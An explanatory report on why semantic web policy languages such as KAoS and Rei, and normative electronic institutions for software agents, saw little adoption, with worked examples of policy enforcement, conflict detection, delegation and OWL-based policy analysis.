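# Why semantic web policy languages and normative agent institutions saw little adoption

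## What problem were these systems built to solve?

Semantic web policy languages and normative agent institutions are two families of formal systems for governing software agents that researchers built mainly between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. The semantic web was a plan to publish web content with meanings that programs could process. Policy languages such as KAoS and Rei used its notations to state what an agent may and must do. Normative agent institutions, or electronic institutions, are software environments, such as auction houses, that admit agents in defined roles and let them act only as the rules allow.

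Few organisations outside the research programmes adopted semantic web policy languages or normative agent institutions. Companies also needed machine-readable rules, but they chose simpler systems such as XACML, Open Policy Agent and Cedar. Researchers had designed the richer systems for open networks where huge numbers of agents, built by people who had never met, would deal with one another. Agents based on large language models have brought something like that world closer, which raises the question of whether such formal rules will be more widely adopted this time.

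### Agents and policies

An agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf with some independence. *EU-funded project launches technology roadmap for agent-based computing*, from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, gives a definition from the European research community which adds that the program acts flexibly to meet its objectives in surroundings it cannot predict. A program that takes the instruction "get me to Boston by Tuesday" and then searches, compares and books is an agent in this sense, but a script that copies files every night at two is not.

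Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues (2003) observed in *KAoS Policy and Domain Services* that agents can do jobs that would be impractical for software under constant human supervision, but that the same independence lets a buggy or malicious agent do severe damage.

Rules change while systems are running, and an organisation often runs programs that it did not write and cannot inspect. It therefore cannot rely on every agent being written correctly in the first place. A policy is a machine-readable rule, kept outside a program's code, about what the program may or must do. Boutaba and Aib's *Policy-Based Management* traces the idea to the shared mainframes of the 1960s. In 1969 Butler Lampson described access rights as a table, with one axis for the parties that use a computer and the other for the files, devices and processes that need protection. Each cell lists rights such as "read" or "write",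 so an administrator can change what a program can do by editing a cell, without touching the program. In the late 1980s Morris Sloman and his doctoral students extended the approach from security to the general running of large distributed systems, including their cost and performance.

Policies regulate components without needing their consent or cooperation, as Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari write in *Policy-Based Governance of Complex Distributed Systems*, and for agents this property matters most. An agent need not even be aware of the rule.

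Suppose that a firm gives each employee a travel agent, meaning a program that books business trips. The firm might write three policies:

- Travel agents may book economy flights.
- Travel agents may not spend more than £500 on a ticket.
- After each booking, the travel agent must send the receipt to the accounts department.

The first two are authorizations, policies that permit or forbid an action. The receipt rule is an obligation, a policy that requires an action, usually after a triggering event. Obligations can be waived, for example when a client pays for the trip.

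Now an employee's agent tries to buy a £620 ticket. An enforcement point, software that sits between the agent and the airline's website, intercepts the request before it leaves the firm and passes the details to a decision point. The decision point looks up the policies that apply, finds the £500 limit and returns "deny", and the enforcement point blocks the purchase. The software that makes the decision is called a policy engine. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, helped to standardise this split between deciding and enforcing.

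At £400 the purchase would go through, and the receipt rule would take effect. Authorizing the purchase took a single decision, but the obligation to provide a receipt stays open until the receipt arrives. The system therefore has to record the obligation and keep track of time, and someone has to decide what happens if the receipt never comes.

### Ontologies and norms

Applying a policy also requires matching the terms in its rules to the terms in a request. If the firm has a rule about "purchases" and the agent's request is labelled "flight booking", the decision point needs grounds for treating a flight booking as a purchase. *The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001), an article in *Scientific American*, illustrated the general problem with a business that hires clowns to deliver birthday balloons. The clown service copies the "addresses" from the business's database,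 but these are billing addresses, many of them post office boxes, so some clowns are sent to post offices.

Their remedy was the ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes, properties and the relations between them. If two databases point to different definitions of "address", a program can tell that the terms differ and look for a way to convert one into the other. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's standards body, adopted the Web Ontology Language, OWL, for writing such vocabularies. Its predecessor was DAML+OIL. In plain English, a fragment of an ontology for the travel firm might read:

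1. Every flight booking is a purchase.
2. Every purchase is a financial transaction.
3. Therefore every flight booking is a financial transaction.

A person writes the first two lines, and a program called a reasoner derives the third. This inference, that everything in one class also belongs to another, is called subsumption. It means that a rule about financial transactions also covers flight bookings, even if the rule's author never thought of flights. Uszok and colleagues also used subsumption to check whether the actions one policy permits overlap with those another forbids, so that an administrator learns of the contradiction when writing the rule.

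OWL is based on description logic, a family of logics that restrict what an author can state so that reasoning always terminates. Berners-Lee and colleagues had instead accepted unanswerable questions in order to have a language versatile enough for the whole web. A security system can hardly do the same, since an enforcement point is useless if it waits forever for an answer.

Unlike the policies in the travel example, a norm can be broken. A driver can exceed a speed limit, for example, but may be fined. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, treat norms as soft constraints, so the system has to monitor agents and then punish violations or reward good conduct. They quote an older complaint by the computer scientists Meyer and Wieringa that specifications often simply rule out illegal behaviour and so don't say what should happen when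 it occurs anyway. The alternative to sanctions is regimentation, which makes the forbidden action impossible, as the firm's enforcement point does for purchases over £500. If the limit were a norm instead, the £620 purchase would go through and the agent might lose its booking rights for a month.

### The open agent society

Researchers developed these systems because they expected agents written by strangers to meet and trade on the open web, an expectation that was strongest between about 1995 and 2005. If one firm had owned all the agents, the problem would have required little theory.

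Nwana and Ndumu's *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* dates the start of the boom in software agents to 1994, when "agent" became a buzzword in the computing press and the consultancy Ovum was already forecasting the size of the market in 2000. The paper, written at British Telecommunications' laboratories about five years into the boom, illustrates what agents promised with a trip from a town outside London to the American East Coast. The traveller's personal agent would bargain with separately owned, profit-seeking programs representing airlines, hotels, railways and car rental firms, and return with an itinerary.

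The 2001 article opened with a similar scene. Lucy's mother needs physical therapy. Lucy's agent gets the prescription from the doctor's agent, looks for well-rated clinics within 20 miles that the insurance covers, and matches their free appointments with Lucy's and her brother Pete's calendars. Pete dislikes the result because the hospital is across town and he would have to drive back in rush hour. His own agent repeats the search with stricter preferences, using access certificates and already sorted data from Lucy's agent. Berners-Lee and colleagues claimed that even agents not designed to work together could exchange data this way if the data came with semantics.

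Researchers called such a setting an open multi-agent system. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, describes agents that different people develop, in different languages and on different designs. The agents represent different parties, pursue their own goals, and may enter or leave at any time. European research planners envisaged a "Universal Information Ecosystem" whose "infohabitants" (people, organisations, smart appliances and the programs acting for them) might number more than a trillion, according to *Sustainable Lifecycles in Information Ecosystems* (2002), the web page of SLIE, a project in their programme.

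Openness makes governance hard because the traveller's agent cannot read the hotel agent's code, and the two have no common employer who could discipline either. LABSS's *ALFEBIITE*, the description of another European project, notes that existing controls relied on encryption, passwords and firewalls. These keep intruders out but do nothing about an agent that enters with a valid password, agrees a price and then fails to deliver.

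Some insiders had doubts at the time. Nwana and Ndumu thought the field was neglecting the dull problems on which everything depended, above all shared vocabulary. For example, a program cannot interpret an agent's question about the "first leg" of a journey unless travel is already established as the subject. They found few papers on the problem and called the hope for open agent applications without a solution "rather naïve". Most of the semantic web community was more confident. According to Hogan's *The Semantic Web*, a retrospective after two decades, its members long agreed that the vision would eventually be realized. Yet in the column *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?*, Hendler (2007), who had co-written the original article, described much research and talk but few real-world implementations.

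### Two responses

One way to deal with a stranger's agent that nobody can vouch for is to attach policies to it from outside. KAoS took this approach, as did Rei with a different logic. Whoever controls the computer or platform the agent runs on places an enforcement point around it. Uszok and colleagues wanted administrators to be able to apply the same policy across different platforms and change it at runtime, while leaving the agents as free and varied as possible. This approach suits an organisation that owns the machines but did not write all the programs on them.

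The other response is to build a place with rules and let agents come to it. d'Inverno and colleagues took the idea from the economist Douglass North, who described institutions as the rules of the game in a society. Their standard example is a Spanish fish market, where sellers deliver fish, buyers register, an auctioneer runs the sale under a strict protocol, and the parties settle their accounts. In the electronic version, each of these activities becomes a "scene" with its own roles and permitted messages, and agents move between scenes along fixed routes. The designers control only what each agent can say and when, not how it works internally. *FM96.5 A Java-based electronic auction house* (1997), presented at a London conference that April, describes an early program of this type. Noriega's doctoral thesis from Barcelona, *Agent Mediated Auctions* (1997), developed the fish market metaphor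 that December. ISLANDER and AMELI, general tools for specifying and running institutions, came later.

Attached policies require control over the platform, and on the open web nobody has that control over a stranger's agent. An institution doesn't need that control, but agents have to want to join. d'Inverno and colleagues state that their model does not apply to systems whose components are unable or unwilling to comply with any governance. A fish market can insist on its rules because it has the fish that buyers want. A trading site is less able to do so if it has no goods yet and its competitors have fewer requirements for visitors.

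### The research programmes

In the United States, much of the money came from defence. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and NASA sponsored KAoS. DARPA's Control of Agent-Based Systems (CoABS) programme aimed to develop ways to control and coordinate large systems of autonomous agents safely, according to *Multi-Agent Systems in Defense and Security*. Within CoABS, Tate, Allsopp and colleagues ran the Coalition Agents Experiment, with further funding from Australian, British and American defence research bodies. A military coalition is a good test case for agents from strangers because allies bring separately built systems and trust one another only partly. DARPA also backed the DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML), in which the KAoS team first wrote its policies.

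The European Union funded this work through the Information Society Technologies part of its Fifth Framework research programme. *Sustainable Lifecycles for Information Ecosystems* dates the SLIE project from April 2000. SLIE linked the University of Edinburgh with groups in Liverpool and Barcelona, and one of its researchers, Vasconcelos, recast electronic institutions in first-order logic and built a distributed platform to run them. CORDIS records a three-year plan for ALFEBIITE, which was to conduct psychological studies of trust, then develop a logic of norm-governed behaviour, and then test it in a simulated society. The researchers also meant to find out whether agents' commitments could become binding legal contracts. A separate EU-funded network, AgentLink, connected the field. The University of Southampton's *AgentLink III* reports that many observers believed agents were the most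 important new paradigm in software since object-orientation, the programming style that had come to dominate the industry. National funds also contributed, with Mexico's science council financing Noriega's thesis and a Spanish project called Agreement Technologies supporting the later formal work in Barcelona.

The defence agencies were possible customers for the work they funded, while the European programmes funded groundwork for a market that did not yet exist.

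### Timeline and two definitions

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1997 | *FM96.5 A Java-based electronic auction house* appears; Noriega completes his thesis on agent-mediated auctions |
| 1998 | First versions of RDF, the data format beneath the semantic web |
| 2000 | SLIE and the second phase of AgentLink begin |
| 2001 | Berners-Lee and colleagues describe the semantic web to a general readership |
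| 2003 | Uszok and colleagues present KAoS policies in description logic |
| 2004 | OWL becomes a W3C standard |
| 2007 | Hendler asks where the agents are |
| 2012 | d'Inverno and colleagues finish a full formal specification of electronic institutions |
| From 2023 | Developers build agents on large language models that browse, buy and write code for their users |

In this report, adoption means production use by organisations other than a system's developers and research sponsors. A bank that relied on KAoS every day to control its own software would count, but a DARPA demonstration of KAoS would not. Rich formal governance means formal rules that do more than allow or deny single requests, by also covering obligations, histories, delegation, sanctions or shared ontologies. A rule that suspends any agent with three missing receipts qualifies, unlike the travel firm's £500 limit, because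 it depends on the agent's history and imposes a sanction.

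## How did KAoS and Rei state and enforce a rule?

KAoS and Rei both let an administrator permit, forbid or require an action, or waive a requirement to act. A KAoS policy describes the actions it covers as a class in an ontology, and the system infers which actions belong to that class. A Rei policy is a logical rule with variables, which an engine tries to prove when someone asks whether an agent may act.

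*Semantic Web Languages for Policy Representation and Reasoning* (Tonti, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2003) compares KAoS and Rei by writing the same rule in both languages and in Ponder. Morris Sloman and others at Imperial College had designed Ponder, which has no ontology, for managing networks and distributed systems. The rule is for an imaginary academic institute where software agents act for professors and students. Professors may send final grades to their students, but only over an encrypted channel and only after the institute's director has approved.

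### The rule in three languages

In KAoS the rule takes up about thirty lines of XML. Without the tags and web addresses it comes down to this:

```
class ExaminationGradePolicyAction:
    EncryptedCommunicationAction
    performedBy     only AgentProfessors
    hasDestination  only AgentStudents
    hasApproval     only AgentInstituteDirector

PosAuthorizationPolicy ExaminationGradePolicy:
    controls              ExaminationGradePolicyAction
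    hasSiteOfEnforcement  SubjectSite
    hasPriority           10
    hasUpdateTimeStamp    446744445544
```

The first block defines a class of actions. An action belongs to it if it is an encrypted communication, the sender is a professor's agent, the recipient is a student's agent and the approval comes from the director. (This is looser than the English rule, for instance because it covers any student and not only the professor's own.)

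The second block is the policy itself. `PosAuthorizationPolicy` makes it a permission, and `controls` links it to the class above. `SubjectSite` places enforcement with the sender, who is the subject of the policy. KAoS uses the priority and the time stamp to rank the policy against others. The policy has no "if" part. *KAoS Policy Management for Semantic Web Services* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) explains that KAoS puts all the conditions into the description of the action, so applying a policy means checking whether a particular action fits that description.

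The Rei version is shorter:

```
action(gradesCommunication, [Stud, Prof], [],
       communicated('grade', Stud, Prof))

has(Prof, right(gradesCommunication,
     (professor(Prof), student(Stud, Prof),
      commType('encrypted'), dataType('Grade'),
      approval(Prof, instituteDirector))))
```

Rei borrows its notation from Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the system searches for a proof. Names that begin with a capital letter are variables. The first statement describes the action by its name, the parties involved, an empty list of preconditions and its effect, which is that the student now has the grade. The second statement gives `Prof` the right to perform the action if `Prof` is a professor, `Stud` is that professor's student, the communication is encrypted, the data is a grade and the director has approved.

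In Ponder the rule looks more like ordinary program code:

```
inst auth+ ExamGradeComm {
  subject  s = prof;
  target   t = CommunicationChannel;
  action   t.communication("Encrypted", data, dest);
  when     data.getType = "Grade"
           && dest == (stud -> select(st | st.professor == s))
           && s.receivedApproval(s.getInstituteDirector()) == 'true';
}
```

`auth+` marks a permission. The subject is any professor's agent, and the target is the protected resource, here the communication channel. The `action` line names a method of the channel, an operation that other programs can call. The `when` clause checks that the data is a grade, that the recipient is among the students whose professor is `s`, and that the director has approved.

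Whoever writes this policy has to know the channel's name and methods in advance, but the policy is then easy to enforce. Tonti and colleagues describe a proxy, a stand-in object with the same methods as the channel. The professor's agent calls the proxy, which checks the caller and the conditions, then either passes the message on or refuses. Ponder's compiler turns each policy into a Java class, so, according to the same comparison, nobody can change a policy while the system is running.

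### Writing a policy in KAoS

KAoS came from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, whose researchers began work on it in the mid-1990s. *New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2008) describes the mature system, which held each policy in three forms: an English sentence for the administrator, OWL for the reasoner and a lookup table for the programs that check requests.

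KAoS has four policy types, since authorizations and obligations can each be positive or negative. The grade policy is a positive authorization, and a ban is a negative one. A positive obligation might make a failing robot notify its teammates, and a negative obligation would waive that duty. Developers build everything else, including delegation, from these four. A policy can also depend on history. For example, it can deny access to anyone with two or more failed logins in the last five days.

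A permission alone doesn't block anything. If a professor's agent sends grades unencrypted, the message falls outside the class the grade policy permits, and the outcome depends on the default for the agent's domain, which is the group an administrator has placed the agent in. If the default is "tyranny", KAoS forbids whatever no policy permits. If it is "democracy", KAoS permits whatever no policy forbids, so the grade policy would change nothing unless another policy banned unencrypted messages.

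Administrators did not have to write any of the XML. In 2003 Uszok and colleagues remarked that a policy in DAML, the notation they used before OWL, was "not meant to be written or analyzed by a human". Administrators instead used a graphical program called KPAT, the KAoS Policy Administration Tool. Its later versions open with a generic sentence:

> [Actor] is [constrained] to perform [controlled action] which has [any attributes]

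Each bracketed part is a link. To enter the grade rule, an administrator would click on the actor and pick professors' agents, set the constraint to "authorized", pick encrypted communication as the action, and add the recipient and the approval as attributes. After each choice, KPAT queries the ontology to narrow the next list, for example to actions that professors' agents can perform. A wizard leads less experienced users through the same choices one at a time.

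KAoS supplied a core ontology of more than 100 classes and properties for general things such as actors, actions, groups and places. Before writing a rule, the institute's developers would have to define professors, students and the director, and attach each definition to the right core class.

When the administrator tries to save the policy, KAoS compares it with the existing ones. It looks for three kinds of conflict: one policy permits what another forbids, one requires what another waives, or one requires what another forbids. Two policies of opposing types conflict if some action could belong to both of their action classes.

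Suppose the registrar has already banned staff agents from sending any message to students' agents. The ban doesn't mention professors or encryption, so a search for matching words would miss the conflict. But the ontology classes professors as staff and encrypted communication as a kind of communication. The reasoner, a theorem prover from Stanford, infers by subsumption that the ban forbids every message the grade policy permits.

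The 2003 version of KAoS could then repair the conflict by a procedure its authors called harmonization, which trims the lower-ranking policy just enough to remove the overlap. They treat each policy as a box with one dimension for the actor, one for the type of action and one for each further property. If the weaker policy is A = A₁ × … × Aₙ and the stronger one is B = B₁ × … × Bₙ, then what remains of A consists of up to n pieces, of which the k-th is

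(A₁ ∩ B₁) × … × (Aₖ₋₁ ∩ Bₖ₋₁) × (Aₖ \ Bₖ) × Aₖ₊₁ × … × Aₙ

Here ∩ means the values that two sets share, and Aₖ \ Bₖ means the values in Aₖ that are not in Bₖ. Each piece overlaps with the stronger policy on the first k−1 dimensions and avoids it on the k-th. If the grade policy outranks the registrar's ban, the ban turns into three narrower ones:

1. Staff other than professors may not send students any message.
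2. Professors may not send students unencrypted messages.
3. Professors may not send students encrypted messages that lack the director's approval.

The piece for the recipient is empty because both policies concern students. These bans, together with the original permission, express the "only" in the English rule, which the permission alone did not. KAoS keeps a pointer to the registrar's original ban so that it can restore the ban if policies change.

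By 2008, KAoS handled policy conflicts more cautiously. If a new policy conflicted with an existing one of the same rank, KAoS rejected the new policy and suggested ways to resolve the conflict. If their ranks differed, it accepted both, and the higher-ranked one applied whenever a request fell under both.

Each policy at first had a numeric priority. When two policies conflicted, the one with the higher priority won, or the more recent one if their priorities were equal. This made checking fast, but Uszok and colleagues found that people had trouble choosing meaningful numbers and remembering how one policy's number compared with the rest. They were therefore adding precedence rules that an administrator could state in words. For example, a domain administrator's policies could outrank a user's, bans could outrank permissions, or policies for one model of robot could outrank policies for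 robots in general.

### Checking a request in KAoS

Inference over an ontology is slower than a lookup, and an agent may send many messages a second. KAoS therefore ran the inference when an administrator wrote or changed a policy, and made only simple comparisons when a request arrived.

The Directory Service, which holds the policies, compiles each OWL policy into something like a hash table, a data structure that finds an entry directly by its key. Each policy's entry lists the attributes of the controlled action and the acceptable values for each. The compiler also translates abstract actions into ones that the software can recognise. For example, if a policy covers publishing weather reports but the application has only a general "publish" method, the compiled entry refers to that method with its content restricted to weather reports.

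The Directory Service sends these tables to Guards, which are the decision points, along with facts the reasoner has already worked out, such as which registered agents count as professors. When an agent joins or leaves, the Directory Service updates the affected Guards. A Guard can save its policies and restart from the saved copy, so it can govern a remote sensor that has no connection to the Directory Service.

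The enforcement points are called Enforcers. Suppose that Professor Green's agent tries to send a grade to a student:

1. The Enforcer intercepts the message before it goes out.
2. It builds a description of the action, with the sender, the recipient, the encryption and the approval, and passes this to the Guard.
3. The Guard goes through its table in order of priority and compares each value with the acceptable ones.
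4. The highest-ranking authorization that fits the action settles the matter. If none fits, the domain's default applies.
5. If the action is permitted, the Guard also gathers any obligations that it triggers, in order of importance.
6. The Enforcer lets the message through or blocks it.

The developers reported in 2004 that an Enforcer's query took less than a millisecond on average. In tests for a DARPA programme, with more than a thousand agents and hundreds of policies, they could check and distribute a policy change within a few seconds. The 2008 paper gives a few milliseconds for the Guard's check and attributes the speed to the Guard not needing a complete OWL reasoner. The division of labour was less strict earlier. The 2004 article still describes the theorem prover as classifying the actions that agents were about to take, although the 2003 comparison already says that KAoS typically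 answered by lookup.

Obligations needed different mechanisms, since blocking a message cannot make an agent send a receipt. Some Enforcers checked whether the required action took place and responded if it didn't. Others, called enablers, helped carry it out. By 2008 developers could also plug in a monitor that notified the responsible parties of apparent violations, and a component that passed an obligation on to another agent.

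KAoS did not come with an Enforcer for every action on every platform. *Representing Security Policies in Web Information Systems* notes that the rest of the system was generic, but enforcement necessarily depended on how each platform worked. For the grade rule, a programmer would have to write code that finds the professors' agents, catches every attempt to send data to a student's agent and describes that attempt in the ontology's terms. Tonti and colleagues called designing an Enforcer "usually a non trivial task", though they expected the work to get easier as libraries of ready-made Enforcers grew.

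### Rights and duties in Rei

Kagal introduced the Rei language in *Rei* (2002), a technical report for Hewlett-Packard's Me-Centric project, which was developing software that adapts to its user's situation. She had found existing policy languages complicated and tied to single uses such as database security, so she designed Rei (Japanese for "universal") to have few constructs and cover every kind of policy. *A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment*, by Kagal, Finin and Joshi, then applied it to offices where people's phones and laptops find printers, lamps and coffee machines over short-range wireless. An administrator can't list every user there in advance, so the policies identify people by attributes such as being an employee or a lab member, not by name.

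Rei's four policy objects correspond to the four policy types in KAoS. The examples are from Kagal and colleagues:

| Policy object | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Permits | University employees may print |
| Prohibition | Forbids | Students may not use the faculty printer |
| Obligation | Requires | Employees must display their badges at work |
| Dispensation | Waives an obligation | John need not pay alimony after his former wife remarries |

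A Rei policy object applies to nobody until a `has` statement assigns it. The statement can name a person, as in `has(john, …)`, or use a variable, in which case everyone who meets the conditions has the right or duty. Rei needs no special construct for roles or groups, because being a professor, for example, can be written as a condition.

Variables also let a rule compare people. Suppose that Green's agent asks to send a grade to Kim's. The engine replaces `Prof` with Green and `Stud` with Kim throughout the rule, then tries to prove each condition. Since `Prof` occurs in both `professor(Prof)` and `student(Stud, Prof)`, the engine must show that Green is a professor and that Kim is Green's student. Kagal and colleagues did not find this variable matching in the semantic web languages of the time, including OWL, so their engine accepted a mixture of semantic web statements and Prolog conditions.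 García Clemente and colleagues describe a later version of Rei in OWL syntax, in which a policy author declares a variable under a name such as `RequesterVar` and writes each condition as a statement about it.

The Prolog form was also much shorter. In Kagal's report, John's right to print takes more than fifty lines in RDF, the semantic web's basic data format, including the supporting definitions, while a comparable right in Prolog takes one line.

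Descriptions of actions could include preconditions and effects. For example, printing a page requires a cartridge and at least one sheet of paper, and uses one sheet. A policy could also combine actions. One policy gives John, as long as he belongs to the lab, the right either to print in black and white and then repeatedly in colour, or to send a single fax.

### Delegation and conflicts in Rei

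In KAoS, an administrator changes what agents may do by changing the policies. Rei also lets the agents change it themselves through speech acts, messages that alter rights and duties when an agent sends them. There were four in 2003:

- *Delegate* gives another agent a right.
- *Revoke* takes a right away.
- *Request* asks for an action or a right. If the other agent accepts, it acquires an obligation in the first case and delegates the right in the second.
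- *Cancel* withdraws a request and whatever followed from it.

By 2005 the language also had commands and promises, which create obligations for the recipient and the sender respectively.

An agent may use a speech act only if it has the right to do so. For example, Professor Green can let an assistant send grades only with the right to delegate that action. Rei treats this right as separate from the right to perform the action, so a manager who isn't allowed to print may still be able to let employees print. A third right lets its holder give others the right to delegate. Each agent that delegates can add conditions, which everyone further along the chain has to meet.

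Rei also distinguishes delegations by how long they last. Suppose Jane may delegate while she is an employee, and she lets a colleague use a printer before she leaves the company. Under a "while-delegation", the default, the colleague loses access when Jane leaves. Under a "when-delegation", the colleague keeps access because Jane only had to be an employee when she granted it.

With so many sources of rights, conflicts are likely. Rei resolves them with meta-policies, which are policies about how to interpret other policies. One kind sets a priority between two rules or two whole policies, so that federal policy can override state policy, for example. The other sets whether permissions or prohibitions take precedence for a set of actions or agents. A meta-policy about the action normally comes before one about the agent, and a general default comes last. Without a meta-policy, prohibitions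 take precedence.

Rei applied the meta-policies when a request arrived, so the registrar's ban would enter the system without a warning. Its conflict with the grade rule would appear only when a professor tried to send a grade. Kagal and colleagues showed that their engine would still always return either yes or no, never both. They also saw practical uses for finding conflicts in advance, as KAoS already did, and were looking for a feasible way to do it.

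### Enforcement in Rei

A program could query the Rei engine with `canPerformAction(Agent, Action)` to check whether an agent had the right to perform an action. If the query left the agent as a variable, the engine returned the agents that had that right. Another query listed an agent's current obligations. But the engine could not intercept messages or make anyone fulfil an obligation. It also relied on a separate monitoring service to report every relevant speech act, and did not account for any that the service missed.

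Tonti and colleagues concluded that Rei offered little or no protection against malicious agents, and counted this among its main drawbacks for practical use. Developers could add enforcement themselves, as Kagal and colleagues did in Vigil, a prototype for controlling the devices in an office. When a user's handheld computer requests access to the printer, a program called the Service Manager passes the request to a Security Agent, which reasons over the Rei policies. The Service Manager then grants or refuses access.

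This worked because Vigil operated the devices on the user's behalf, so every request had to pass through it. Vigil also used only Rei's roles, rights, prohibitions, delegation and revocation. It left out obligations, which an office system cannot enforce by refusing a request.

### Promises and drawbacks

The developers expected a great deal from ontologies. Tonti and colleagues wrote that semantically rich policies can "reduce human error, simplify policy analysis, reduce policy conflicts, and facilitate interoperability". Uszok and colleagues added in 2004 that any tool able to read OWL could analyse KAoS policies without KAoS itself, and that this advantage would grow as the semantic web spread. They considered new XML-based access control languages such as XACML too limited for the sophisticated applications that semantic web advocates had in mind. In 2008 they still thought it would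 be hard to serve demanding new applications without something like OWL.

The 2003 comparison summed up its case in a table, which sets KAoS and Rei together against Ponder on four criteria:

| Criterion | Semantic web languages | Ponder |
|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Describe any complex environment at several levels of abstraction; authors can add concepts while the system runs | Controls particular kinds of behaviour in object-oriented systems; authors extend it at compile time |
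| Analyzability | Support reasoning, conflict detection and queries directly; organisations that share policies must agree on an ontology | Needs a translation into another logic to detect conflicts; organisations that share policies must agree on interfaces |
| Ease of use | Unskilled users need special tools to write and interpret policies | Designed for simple writing and direct reading |
| Enforceability | Needs skilled programmers or sophisticated automation | Detailed policies map directly onto enforcement mechanisms |

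The semantic web languages do better on the first two criteria and Ponder on the last two. Tonti and colleagues nevertheless concluded that ontologies bring more advantages than drawbacks. Five of the six authors worked at the institute that built KAoS. Their comparison used a single rule and did not measure how long people took to write policies or how many mistakes they made, and they described their findings as preliminary. García Clemente and colleagues, at the University of Murcia in Spain, also rated enforcement "complex" for semantic languages and "easy" for the others, but they based their table partly on the one by Tonti and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence.

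Policies in semantic web languages are long and very difficult to read. A graphical editor such as KPAT hides the text, but its developers have to keep updating it as the underlying ontologies change. Rei's simpler notation is one more language to learn, and users with little background in logic find it hard. Easier sharing between organisations also depends on their first agreeing on a common ontology.

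Tonti and colleagues saw enforcement as the critical problem. The more abstract a policy is, the further it is from anything a computer can intercept, and programmers usually have to write some of the enforcement code by hand for each platform. Ponder's policies were closer to the code, which Tonti and colleagues gave as the reason many existing systems had adopted it. They wrote that developers would need libraries of enforcement mechanisms and tools that generate enforcement code for semantic policy languages to spread.

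## What could OWL express and check, and at what cost?

KAoS found conflicts by having a reasoner check whether two classes of actions overlap. Other questions about a set of rules also come down to questions about classes, so an administrator can ask them before any agent makes a request. Kolovski, in *Logic-Based Access Control Policy Specification and Management*, describes several such checks:

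- Redundancy: would any decision change if the administrator deleted this rule?
- Coverage: is there a request that no rule permits or forbids?
- Verification: can the policy ever violate a stated property, such as "junior developers never sign expense reports"?
- Change analysis: which requests did the old policy deny that the new one permits?

For example, a coverage check at the travel firm would find an £80 train ticket, which is neither an economy flight nor over the £500 limit.

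Most semantic web policy languages lacked these checks. Kolovski found none in the languages he surveyed, apart from subsumption in KAoS. The fullest demonstration of what OWL could do for policies instead used XACML, an industry access-control language that has no ontology.

### Turning XACML rules into classes

Kolovski, Hendler and Parsia (2007), in *Analyzing Web Access Control Policies*, translated XACML into description logic so that ordinary OWL reasoners could analyse it. Their example is a company in which the first rule that fits a request decides it:

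1. Managers may read and write reports.
2. Developers may read reports.
3. Nobody may do anything else.
4. Developers may write reports.

The translation turns each rule's condition into a class of requests. Rule 2 becomes

∃role.Developer ⊓ ∃action.read ⊓ ∃resource.Report

Here ∃role.Developer means "has at least one role that is Developer", and ⊓ means "and". The order of the rules is harder to translate, because in description logic no statement can override another. Kolovski and colleagues first wrote the rules in an extended logic with priorities, then removed the priorities by subtraction. If a permission with condition C ranks below denials with conditions D₁, …, Dₖ, it takes effect only for requests in the class

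C ⊓ ¬(D₁ ⊔ … ⊔ Dₖ)

where ¬ means "not" and ⊔ means "or". Combining these classes for all the permissions gives every request that the policy permits.

To check that developers can never write reports, the reasoner searched for a possible request that the policy permits and in which a developer writes a report. It found one from a person who is both a manager and a developer. Kolovski and colleagues added a statement that nobody can hold both roles, but the reasoner then found another, in which a developer asks to read and write in a single request and so satisfies rule 2. After they restricted rule 2 to requests with one action, the property held. Both loopholes came from unstated assumptions. Rule 4 was redundant because rule 3 outranks it and covers the same requests.

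### Test policies and running times

Kolovski and colleagues tried the method on the access policy of Continue, a program for managing conference paper submissions. Pellet, an open-source OWL reasoner, took 10.6 seconds to prepare the policy and then an average of 0.42 seconds to check each of 12 properties. Margrave, a tool designed for XACML, took 0.9 seconds to prepare the policy and less than a millisecond per property. Linking the policy's terms to Galen, an ontology with 3,097 classes, raised Pellet's time per property to 1.09 seconds, after it had spent 49 seconds classifying the ontology.

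Kolovski (2008), in *A Logic-Based Framework for Web Access Control Policies*, compared his OWL tool with Margrave and a third analyser on five published policies. His tool was the slowest at verification, taking around a second, but it loaded every policy within a few seconds. Margrave could load only two of the five because the others used features it did not support. The third analyser needed more than 100 seconds to load some policies and timed out on one after 16 minutes. Kolovski's tool also found a redundant rule that Continue's developers had evidently missed in their policy.

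He then turned to two larger sets of rules that depended on ontologies. He wrote one with staff at NASA headquarters to control access to data about the agency's computer systems, and each query took less than ten seconds. The other used a healthcare standard and scenarios from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It contained 107 policy sets, and his tool could verify properties in a few seconds.

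Such speeds are fine for an administrator checking a draft policy, but too slow for a busy decision point. Kolovski and colleagues intended the analysis for design and audit, not enforcement. The analysis also treated every decision as a yes or no. Kolovski left obligations to future work because most logics for rules that change over time are hard to combine with description logic. The best evidence for OWL's analyses therefore concerns authorizations, which simpler languages can also express.

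### "Their own students"

The KAoS encoding published by Tonti and colleagues lets professors write to any student, and OWL offered no way to limit this to their own students. An OWL class description has no variables, so it cannot require the sender of a message and the recipient's professor to be the same individual.

The KAoS developers encountered the same limit in their applications. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Applying KAoS Services to Ensure Policy Compliance for Semantic Web Services*, give the example of a service that may return the results of a calculation only to the parties that supplied the data. To express such rules, they added role-value maps to KAoS. A role-value map follows two chains of properties from the same starting point and requires the values at the end of one chain to equal, or to be among, the values at the end of the other. For the grade rule, it could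 be written as

hasDestination ⊆ performedBy ∘ hasStudent

The left side leads from a message to its recipients. The right side leads from the message to its sender and then to the sender's students. The map requires every recipient to be one of those students.

Role-value maps are easy to check for a single message but hard to reason about in general. In *Rule-based and Ontology-based Policies*, Toninelli, Bradshaw and colleagues trace them to KL-ONE, an early system for representing knowledge, and cite a 1989 proof that subsumption in KL-ONE is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether one concept includes another. Description logics had dropped features like role-value maps to avoid this problem.

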